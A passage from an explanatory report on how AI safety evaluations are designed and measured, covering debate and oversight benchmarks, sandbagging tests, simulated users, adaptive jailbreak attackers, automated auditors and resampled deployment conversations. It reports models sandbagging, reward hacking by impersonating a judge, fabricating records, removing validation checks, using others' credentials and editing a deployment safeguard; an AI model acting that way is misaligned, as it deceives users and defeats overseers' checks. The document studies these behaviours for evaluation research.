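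This rule changed the interpretation of one of OpenAI's own results. In a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability, the monitorability score appeared to fall late in a model's training. The prompts designed to cause sandbagging were having less and less effect, and many of the remaining wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, so the lower score did not show that the model was hiding its sandbagging better. With the new filter, the eligible share fell below 10% from about step 600 of training, so OpenAI would no longer report a score for that period.

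A missing score can therefore be good news about the model, but readers can't tell unless the evaluator explains it. A blank cell could mean that the prompts rarely caused sandbagging, so too few items were eligible, or that nobody ran the test.

If the evaluator still needs a precise score, the safest remedy is to draw more candidate items from the same source and run each item more times. A more forceful hint would also produce more eligible items, but it would change what the test measures, so the evaluator would have to retest the older models with the same hint.

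## Choosing tasks for oversight experiments as models improve

In oversight experiments, a weaker judge (a person or a model) has to decide whether a stronger model's answer is right. The questions must be too hard for the judge alone but not for the stronger model, and the researchers need reliable answers to check the judge's decisions against.

As models improve, oversight tasks usually become too easy for the judge first, because the judge is often a recent model too. A judge that already answers 95% of the questions correctly can gain at most five percentage points from any kind of help.

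### GPQA

David Rein and colleagues at New York University released GPQA in 2023 for use in oversight experiments. Specialists who had a PhD or were working towards one wrote multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Two other specialists in the same field answered each question in turn, and the writer could revise it after the first answer. Three people with similar training in other fields then tried to answer it with unrestricted web access. If non-experts could reach the right answers with help from an AI model but not with a search engine, researchers would have evidence that the model's help worked.

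The experts chose the right answer 65% of the time and the non-experts 34%, according to the benchmark catalogue labindex.pages.dev. Guessing would give 25%. The experts' accuracy rises to 74% if the mistakes they clearly recognised afterwards are excluded.

Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. insidejob.pages.dev's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) describes these as questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Each question had three non-experts, so at most one can have answered it correctly. A question would meet this non-expert condition 10% of the time if each non-expert had an 80% chance of answering correctly, and 84% of the time if all three guessed.

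The rule also inflates the experts' scores. labindex.pages.dev lists their accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%, which is below 100% probably because the researchers allowed some mistakes that the experts acknowledged. insidejob.pages.dev lists 69.7%, which OpenAI published in 2024 after giving the questions to experts it had recruited. Experts whose own answers helped select the questions should do better on them than newcomers, again because of regression to the mean.

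Transformer reported that models reached human level on GPQA within a year of its release. By September 2026, the top three models on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, a spread of one and a half questions, and Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models. The research organisation Epoch AI calls GPQA "clearly saturated". According to labindex.pages.dev, Epoch AI has also estimated that 5% to 10% of the questions are invalid and that the highest meaningful score is about 95%.

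The stronger model in an oversight experiment is supposed to know the answers, but cheaper models now know them too. On GPQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 95.45% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 94.44%, so a study with the first as adviser and the second as judge would start with a gap of two questions out of 198. GPQA can still be used with human judges, since a chemist is no better at genetics than in 2023. But researchers would have to keep AI-written answers out of the judges' web searches, which was hardly an issue when Rein and colleagues collected their data.

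Epoch AI suggests making new benchmarks by giving up one feature of the old ones: text-only questions, easy grading, short tasks, or human experts outperforming the models. Oversight researchers would struggle to give up easy grading, because they need to know when the judge is wrong.

### Debates about a story the judge can't read

Researchers can also keep the judge ignorant by withholding information. They have done this mainly in studies of debate, a method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

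*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), an early experiment with human judges, found that they were most accurate when they saw no arguments.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result with longer debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They used science-fiction stories about 28,000 characters long from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. For each question, most of five readers with 45 seconds to look at the story had picked a wrong answer, which makes the question hard for a judge in a hurry. Every reader without a time limit had picked the right answer, which makes that answer trustworthy.

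The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, could read the whole story. The judge saw only their arguments and short verified quotations, at most 1.8% of an average story per round. In 91% of the debates, the judge was close to undecided at the start, giving each of the two possible answers a probability between 45% and 55%.

The experiment compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser who has a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the difference disappeared.

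In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did find a difference with models as debaters. They generated up to 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive one. The table shows how often their judges chose the correct answer from two options.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
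| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The model judge scored 48% without access to the stories, which is what guessing would produce, so it had not memorised them. A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%.

Questions about a story hidden from the judge have a practical advantage over hard science questions, because greater ability doesn't help a judge with a text it has never seen. The judge's disadvantage can therefore last through many generations of models, provided the texts are new. The QuALITY stories are in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4's training data probably included them.

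### What happened without the hidden text

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate also helps when the judge has the same information as the debaters. It used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. Five others, including GPQA and a mathematics test, had no article, so the judge's only disadvantage was being a weaker model. The ninth included images that everyone could see. In the main experiments, the debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro.

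When the article was hidden from the judges, debate helped all of them except the weakest. But all the judges did best when they read the article themselves. Without the information gap, the results on the five text tasks were much less clear.

| Judge | Accuracy after a debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
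| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle judges the most informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. Debate helped the two middle judges only slightly or not at all. Some of the gains on the hidden stories must therefore have come from the quotations, which gave the judge facts it lacked. It's unclear how much came from the arguments.

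### Performance gap recovered

Researchers often want to compare methods of supervision across tasks of different difficulty. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced a measure for this called performance gap recovered (PGR). Their experiments at OpenAI had three steps. They trained a small model on correct answers and recorded its score as the weak performance. They had this model label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a large model on the labels to get the supervised performance. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to find its ceiling. Then

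PGR = (supervised − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

A performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0 means that the large model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that the supervisor's mistakes did not lower the large model's performance. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, the PGR was typically about 0.5 on language tasks. It rose to nearly 0.8 when the training also rewarded GPT-4 for keeping its own confident answers. The PGR was only about 0.1 for predicting which ChatGPT response people prefer.

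The measure becomes imprecise when the weak model and the ceiling are close. If each of the three scores has an independent standard error of σ, the standard error of the ratio is approximately

SE = σ × √(1 + PGR² + (1 − PGR)²) / (ceiling − weak)

The table applies this to two experiments in which every score has a standard error of one percentage point.

| Weak | Supervised | Ceiling | PGR | Standard error of PGR |
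|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 90% | 20 / 30 = 0.67 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 92% | 93% | 2 / 3 = 0.67 | 0.42 |

The square root is 1.25 in both rows, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from dividing by 3 points instead of 30. The usual 95% interval for the second experiment runs from −0.15 to 1.48, which includes both complete failure and complete success. To match the first experiment's precision, the researchers would need standard errors of a tenth of a point, which takes a hundred times as many questions, or about 90,000 instead of 900 for a score of 90%. If all three models answer the same questions, some of the random error cancels out and the real errors are smaller, but the researchers have to estimate by how much.

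Real tests often have standard errors above one point. Epoch AI put the standard error of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 84.8% on GPQA Diamond at 2.6 points. If all three scores had that error, the gap between the weak and ceiling scores would have to be about 32 points for a PGR of 0.67 to have a standard error of 0.1. Hiding text from the weak judge makes it easy to create a gap that large. In the story debates of Khan and colleagues, the model judges scored 48%, 76% and 92.5%, which gives a PGR of about 0.6 and a gap of more than 44 points.

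Researchers can also report how many percentage points the supervised model falls short of the ceiling, as *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) does. It compares four ways of training models that predict human preferences and reports that weak supervision lowers accuracy by 0.23 to 2.83 points. If each score had a one-point error, the shortfall would be 10 ± 1.4 points in the first row of the table and 1 ± 1.4 in the second, where the error is larger than the shortfall and the experiment couldn't measure the loss. Points alone can also mislead, because a one-point shortfall is a fine result when the gap was 30 points and a poor one when it was 1.5, so papers should give all three scores.

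A weaker supervisor would widen the gap again but also change the problem. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that in image recognition, PGR fell steadily as the supervisor lagged further behind the student. Burns and colleagues found that larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks and less on chess puzzles. A rise in PGR from one year's pair of models to the next may therefore reflect the choice of pair.

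Some researchers avoid saturation by experimenting on small models. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the weak teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, making both far smaller than the models people use. Two human researchers reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 in seven days, and a team of Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five more days. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain disappeared in production. Small models keep the measurement precise, but a method that works on them may not work on larger ones.

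### Three replacements from 2026

For *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for tasks whose answers a program can check and found that most available benchmarks were saturated or had unreliable answers. They chose 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The last column gives the judge's gain over consultancy in macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

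| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

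Among the programming pairs, debate gave no gain to the pair with the widest gap in solving ability and the largest gain to the pair with the narrowest. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. They acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Still, anyone choosing a task should first measure how well both models judge solutions, since their ability to produce solutions can be a poor guide to whether debate will help.

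*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used a judge's verdicts to train a model. Such training risks reward hacking, in which the model learns to get the judge's approval without solving the task. The researchers chose competition-style mathematics problems that neither the judge nor the model in training had mastered. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved 66.7% of them. The model in training started slightly below that and overtook the judge after a little training, so its advantage over the judge came from what it could learn.

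Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments impersonating the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% before declining. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%. The researchers describe this as recovering 45% of the performance gap:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 0.45

This ratio differs from the one Burns and colleagues defined because its starting point is a rival training method. With the judge's own 66.7% as the weak score, their ratio would be 0.76 with a critic and 0.56 without one. The 45% is also imprecise because the gap is only 4.7 points. The paper's confidence limits imply a standard error of about 0.15, so the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 75%. It is much more certain that the critic helped at all, since the estimate is about three standard errors above zero.

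Kenton and colleagues contrast their choice of task with that in a study by Wells and colleagues from about the same time. The model in that study could already solve most of the study's easier problems before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments), which handicapped it to leave room for improvement.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used obscure knowledge instead of hidden text in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Judges chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

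| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |

The topics were obscure to people but not to the models, which had only about 15 points left to gain, so the models' results are weak evidence about judges that really don't know the subject. The human result also needs caution, because the human judges started below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. If they had dropped their prior beliefs and guessed, about 46 would have been right, and 53 is not significantly more than that.

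Advisers can also mislead people most easily on subjects they know least about. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that language models were equally persuasive with true and false claims when the listener had little confidence. False claims were less persuasive than true ones only when the listener was already confident of the truth. A task where the judge already knows part of the answer will therefore make supervision look safer than it would be on the questions that matter, which judges know less about.

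### Picking the questions a judge gets wrong

None of the three studies selected individual questions based on the judge's mistakes. This would be an easy way to make a saturated task harder, but it carries the risks of any adversarial filter. Suppose that all of a judge's mistakes on a set of two-option questions were unlucky guesses. If the researchers keep only those questions, the judge will get about half of them right on a second attempt without any help. Researchers who recorded its unaided score as 0% would then measure a gain of about 50 points even from a useless debate, so they need to test the judge unaided again after selecting the questions.

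It also matters whether researchers keep only the questions that the stronger model answers correctly. This would remove most questions with a wrong answer key, because a strong model seldom agrees with a wrong key. But it would also remove every case in which the stronger model is mistaken, and a supervisor most needs to catch those. In a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, when a single adviser chose its own answer, the judge was as convinced by wrong answers as by right ones. The researchers could not have found this using only questions that the adviser answered correctly.

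### Artificial gaps or uncertain answers

Hiding a text from the judge lets researchers control how much less the judge knows than the debaters, and the researchers know the right answer. It also resembles some real supervision, such as checking an agent's work on a codebase too long for anyone to read. Kenton and colleagues object that very capable AI systems will differ from people in reasoning and creativity as well as in what they have read. Researchers can separate these differences by using the same questions in more than one form. Kenton and colleagues did this with GPQA, giving the debaters an explanatory article in one version but not the other. If debate helps the judge only when the debaters have the article, it is mainly helping by supplying facts.

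The 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues included a weakened judge, which had the same information as the debaters but couldn't think it through, because it had to decide without a chain of thought and in fewer than fifty words. The critic learned to bluff this judge with invented quotations. Letting the other side reply made the judge more reliable, though it had not helped the normal judge. The handicap therefore revealed a weakness and a possible remedy that had not appeared with the normal judge. But a capable model forced to be brief may make different mistakes from a person who doesn't understand the subject, so the remedy also needs testing on people.

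Hard tasks with uncertain answers are closest to the intended use. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much an experiment reveals about whether a new model is scheming (secretly working against its developers). Proposed oversight methods break such problems into smaller ones, on the assumption that one person can judge each part correctly. But according to the paper, experts will probably disagree about some of the parts too.

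Uncertain answers make a method of supervision look less effective. If the key is wrong for a share e of two-option questions, and the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the key's, a judge with true accuracy a will appear to score

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a tenth of the answers in the key are wrong, a real improvement from 60% to 80% is measured as 58% to 74%, and if a fifth are wrong, as 56% to 68%. More questions can make up for the smaller measured gain, but they can't correct for a key that repeats a mistake common among experts. On questions with that mistake, a debate that leads the judge to the correct answer lowers the score.

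Programming and mathematics avoid the uncertainty because a program can check the final answer. But a weak judge is also least necessary on these tasks, since developers could train directly on the program's result. Researchers who want hard questions with firm answers could use ones that a planned experiment will settle, recording the judge's verdict now and grading it when the result arrives. This takes months, and the stronger model may not know the answer either.

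## Replacing fixed sets with generated or refreshed tests

Even a well-chosen fixed set of items will eventually become too easy or leak into training data. Evaluators can instead produce new test conversations for each new model they test. They can do this in three main ways, each best suited to a different question.

| Method | Source of the test conversations | Question it answers best |
|---|---|---|
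| Simulated users and adaptive attackers | One model plays a user or attacker and responds to the tested model | Does good behaviour last when someone keeps pushing? |
| Model-written scenarios | A model invents the situation, the tools and the people in it | Can anything make this model misbehave in a particular way, and under what conditions? |
| Resampled conversations | Real conversations, in which the new model writes the next reply | How often will the misbehaviour occur in ordinary use? |

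### Simulated users

OpenAI uses simulated users to test how models handle conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. One model plays the user and reads each of the tested model's replies before writing its next message, so the conversation can go differently with every model. OpenAI found these tests particularly useful in areas where its earlier tests had become saturated.

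A fixed test can also contain a long conversation, but another model wrote the earlier replies. A tested model that would have responded to the user's distress at the second message then has to continue from replies that didn't address it. With a simulated user, the tested model continues from its own earlier replies, so small mistakes can build up as they would in real use.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) recommends this kind of test. It warns that a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Business Standard describes an example from the paper in which a user prepares a romance scam while claiming to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, and only the whole conversation shows that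 the user is looking for vulnerable people.

Anthropic marks such a conversation as failed if any of the model's replies is inappropriate, while OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that follow its policies. Suppose a model writes 20 replies in each of 100 conversations, and 20 of the 2,000 replies are bad. It scores 99% by message. By conversation, it scores 99% if all the bad replies are in one conversation, but 80% if they are in 20 different ones. Scoring by conversation is closer to counting the people affected, but it penalises a model for having longer conversations.

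Simulated users are imperfect substitutes for people. A model playing someone in distress may write more clearly than a real person would, or reveal the character's intentions too early. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, a guide for grant applicants, advises them to say how simulated behaviour may differ from real behaviour and to check it against real use. It suggests at least 100 different items for a complex multi-turn test, compared with 1,000 for a simple one. By the rule of three, if 100 conversations produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

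Selecting on past failures also causes problems for these tests. OpenAI built its dynamic tests around cases in which its existing models had responded poorly. GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas, but some of that improvement could come from the choice of cases.

### Attackers that adapt

The adaptive attackers in OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test work like simulated users, except that they try to get forbidden help. Such a test can stay useful longer than a list of known jailbreaks because evaluators can replace the attacker with a stronger one. But replacing the attacker also changes the test's difficulty. The table shows invented success rates for two attackers against two models.

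| Tested model | Last year's attacker succeeds | This year's attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 20% | 60% |
| This year's model | 5% | 20% |

If the developer reports only each year's newest attacker against that year's newest model, the success rate is 20% in both years and the model seems not to have improved. When both models face the same attacker, whether old or new, the newer model does much better. The evaluator therefore has to keep the old attacker and run both attackers on both models.

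An attacker can also get weaker. If its developer updates the underlying model and the new version refuses to write manipulative messages, every tested model will look safer. Evaluators can catch this by reading the failed attacks and counting those in which the attacker made no serious attempt at manipulation.

Two models face different tests even when the attacker and budget are the same. A model that explains its refusals in detail gives the attacker more useful information than one that says only "I can't help with that". Evaluators should not correct for this, because it is a real difference in how easy the models are to attack. But it prevents them from comparing the two models item by item, as they could with a fixed set.

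### Scenarios written and run by models

Simulated users and attackers usually start from a situation that the evaluator has chosen, but a model can also invent the situation. Petri, an open-source program that Anthropic released in October 2025, works this way. The evaluator writes a few sentences describing what to explore. An auditor model then writes the tested model's instructions, plays the user, and makes up the results of any tools the tested model uses. If an approach produces nothing useful, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it for traits such as deception.

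Petri is suited to exploring many kinds of misbehaviour. Bloom, which Anthropic released two months later, measures how often and how strongly a model shows one chosen behaviour, such as sabotage. It works in four stages:

1. A model studies a description of the behaviour and any example transcripts.
2. A model writes scenarios meant to bring the behaviour out.
3. A model runs the scenarios, playing the user and the tools.
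4. A judge scores each transcript.

Bloom can write new scenarios for every run, so developers can't train on the exact items. However, two runs may then differ in difficulty.

To check Bloom's judges, Anthropic had people score 40 transcripts by hand. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores. With only 40 transcripts, the true correlation could be from about 0.75 to 0.92. A high correlation also doesn't rule out a lenient judge, because one that rated every transcript two points too mildly would still put the transcripts in the right order. Anthropic also tested Bloom on ten versions of Claude, each set up to show a particular quirk. Bloom distinguished nine of them from ordinary Claude, which shows that it can find strong, deliberate tendencies but is weaker evidence that it can find weak ones.

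Petri and Bloom both check whether their scenarios are realistic. A later version of Petri flags messages that look artificial so that the auditor can rewrite them. Bloom's judge can rate the realism of each transcript, and evaluators can drop those rated unrealistic. But comparisons can become unfair if evaluators drop more transcripts for one model than for another, as with any test that uses separate items for each model.

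The UK's AI Security Institute used a version of Petri for the hacking challenges in which Astra attacked outside software projects. OpenAI reports that language models simulated every tool response, so Astra could not reach any real system. This let the institute observe whole attacks, including ones in which Astra created fake identities and made useful contributions to win developers' trust. Astra often asked the user for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after only automated messages (27%). It would be hard to write a fixed test that anticipated all of these actions.

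The same test also shows that results can depend heavily on the details of a scenario. Astra went beyond the challenge thirty times less often when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. If a generator had always stated the rules that clearly, the test would have found only the lower rate. Generating more scenarios would not have helped, because they would all have stated the rules just as clearly.

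Evaluators can estimate how many kinds of failure a generator's tests miss by comparing its scenarios with misbehaviour found in real use. Suppose monitoring has found 50 incidents and the generator has written scenarios resembling 35 of them. Its tests probably miss around 30% of the kinds of failure that monitoring can find. They may miss a larger share of the kinds that monitoring can't find.

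OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the company's own auditor agents, which use a large amount of computing power to change tasks and environments, observe how the tested model responds, and adapt. They have found models that used other people's credentials, removed validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated replacement records without telling the user. Such findings show what a model can be led to do, but not how often it will do it. If an auditor tries 10,000 variations and reports the three that worked, it has found three real faults, but its success rate depends mostly on how well it searched.

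### Graders that favour their relatives

All these methods produce far more text than people can read, so evaluators have to rely on model graders. According to Business Standard, Anthropic has observed that these graders may overlook harmful information, prefer longer responses, or favour models from their own company. A grader may also pass a response that contains harmful instructions because it includes a warning.

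Suppose two models from different companies each misbehave in 10% of conversations. A grader made by the first company misses 40% of the first model's failures and 10% of the second's. The measured failure rates are then 6% and 9%, so the first model appears to fail a third less often, although the true rates are the same. The evaluator can detect this by having people grade a sample from each model and calculating the grader's error rates separately for each. Checking the grader only on an evenly mixed sample would show that it misses 25% of failures but would hide the difference between the models.

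Anthropic advises using a grader from outside the group of models under test. Where that isn't possible, evaluators can use graders from several companies and check whether the ranking changes. Favouritism is a smaller problem when a developer compares only its own models, since the grader may favour all of them about equally. But it could still favour the model whose writing style is most like its own.

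### Resampling real conversations

OpenAI's third method starts from what people really ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep everything in the conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
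3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and measure how often it occurs. This is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

The last step is unusual among alignment evaluations because it can show that the test was wrong. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to deceiving users about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although those forecasts used a method they had improved after the model's release.

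The researchers also made forecasts from OpenAI's curated sets of difficult prompts. When the real rate of a misbehaviour had changed at least 1.5-fold between models, resampling predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The curated sets did so 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Both percentages are rough because the comparison covered at most 27 cases, but it suggests that a better score on a curated set is weak evidence that a problem will become rarer in use.

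The resampling forecasts of how often each misbehaviour would occur were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model would have worked about as well on average. Resampling did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but worse in most of the other categories, so it is mainly useful for warning that a rate will change.

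The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

To find out why such errors occurred, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue both its own conversations and its predecessor's. When it continued its own, any difference from its real rate had to come from the artificial environment. The artificial environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

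The researchers also tested whether the method could find new problems. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of resampled conversations would have found it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, and they ran the search after that behaviour was already known.

### Privacy and changes in traffic

Because real conversations contain private information, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business customers and conversations with attached files, and removed identifying details automatically. The forecasts therefore describe only the remaining conversations. If people attach files mostly for work, for example, the forecasts may miss failures that are common at work.

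Removing personal details can also distort the results. In its test of GPT-5.5, OpenAI saw an apparent rise in fabricated facts but suspected that its privacy filter was causing false alarms, possibly more for one model than the other. For example, a grader might treat a correct detail as invented because the filter had removed the message it came from.

The conversations change from month to month. For the typical misbehaviour, rates varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this. To compare two models fairly, evaluators can have both continue the same conversations, so that any change in traffic affects both. A forecast can still be wrong if people use the new model differently, for example by asking it to book flights when the old one couldn't.

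Resampling usually produces only one new reply per conversation. If the new model would gradually encourage an unhealthy attachment over 50 messages, its one reply in another model's conversation may look fine. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from simulating more turns, but they were testing how accurately they could forecast known misbehaviours. Simulated users are better suited to studying harm that develops slowly.

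Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and they correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. An outsider could use this method to look for large problems, but it would often get small differences between models wrong.

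### Simulating a coding agent's tools

A chatbot needs only the conversation to reply, but a coding agent also reads files, runs programs and contacts other services. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has a second language model simulate the tool responses.

Williams and colleagues gave this simulator the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services. For many commands, the simulator can run the copied code and return the true result. To measure realism, they showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. If the judge can't tell them apart, it will be right half the time.

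| Test | Model that continued the task | Judge | Judge picked the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, no aids | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | 88.4% |
| Williams and colleagues, all four aids | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.5 system card | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 52.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra system card | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.4% |

A result near 50% can mean that the simulation is realistic or that the judge is poor at spotting fakes. A poor judge is a less likely explanation for the first two rows, because a similar judge easily recognised the simulation without aids. Williams and colleagues also spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge in turn. Astra's higher figure may reflect a better judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than a worse simulation. The judge may also have recognised Astra's way of working rather than a fault in the tool responses, because another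 model had produced the original.

A tested model may notice flaws that the judge misses. Astra voiced suspicion in the simulation more often than the models in the original sessions had. The problem may grow. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI used the simulator before releasing GPT-5.5 and found the new model slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories. Nearly all the misbehaviour was minor, and serious cases made up 0.01% for both models. Reviewers sorted the flagged cases by situation and action and found that GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on what it could change, and acted when the user had only asked a question.

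When OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal tasks with Astra, the monitor raised about half as many serious flags as for GPT-5.6 Sol. The flagged cases show failures that few people would think to test for. In one, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, a safeguard allowed deployment only from the main version of the code, and Astra changed the deployment script to make an exception. Neither user had written anything meant to provoke misbehaviour.

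These results cover work by OpenAI's employees, whose tasks and access are unusual. OpenAI treats the results as evidence about risks inside the company rather than as a direct measure of safety for customers.

### Why a failure rate of 17.8% and one of 0.056% are both useful

GPT-5.5's failure rate for harassment was 17.8% on curated cases and an estimated 0.056% in representative conversations. These rates measure different things. Readers who saw only the first might expect harassment in about one in six conversations, while those who saw only the second might think the model had almost no room to improve.

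The curated set is an efficient way to find failures. At a failure rate of 17.8%, 1,000 cases produce 178 failures. At a rate of 0.056%, developers would need to resample almost 318,000 turns to find as many. The curated set also shows how the model responds in situations that affect few people but matter a great deal to them.

The representative estimate of overall harm is about 560 flagged turns in a million. The number reaching users should be lower, because the estimate leaves out OpenAI's other safeguards. The estimate also includes failures in conversations that nobody thought to put in the curated set, so it can move in the opposite direction from the curated set's results.

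Suppose 0.2% of turns are as difficult as the curated cases. The table shows how the figures for GPT-5.5 could then arise, and includes a hypothetical successor for comparison.

| Model | Failure rate on difficult turns | Failure rate on other turns | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.8% | 0.020% | 0.056% |
| Successor | 8.9% | 0.050% | 0.068% |

The successor fails half as many of the curated cases, but users encounter about a fifth more harassment. Its developers would need the curated set to see that their work on difficult cases had succeeded and the representative sample to see that something else had gone wrong.

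### Severe events that a sample misses

The main weakness of representative samples is that they can miss rare disasters. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing it.

The monitor in OpenAI's coding simulation grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4, with 4 meaning the action is part of a broader misaligned plan. Astra never received a 4 in 54,218 tasks. By the rule of three, such actions could still occur as often as once in about 18,000 tasks, even if the monitor never missed one.

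Monitors miss some misbehaviour, especially unfamiliar kinds. OpenAI tested the monitor it used for GPT-5.5 by removing one category of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions and having it grade real examples of that category. The monitor still gave 95% of the serious cases a grade of at least 2, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3, the grade that would normally bring a case to a person's attention.

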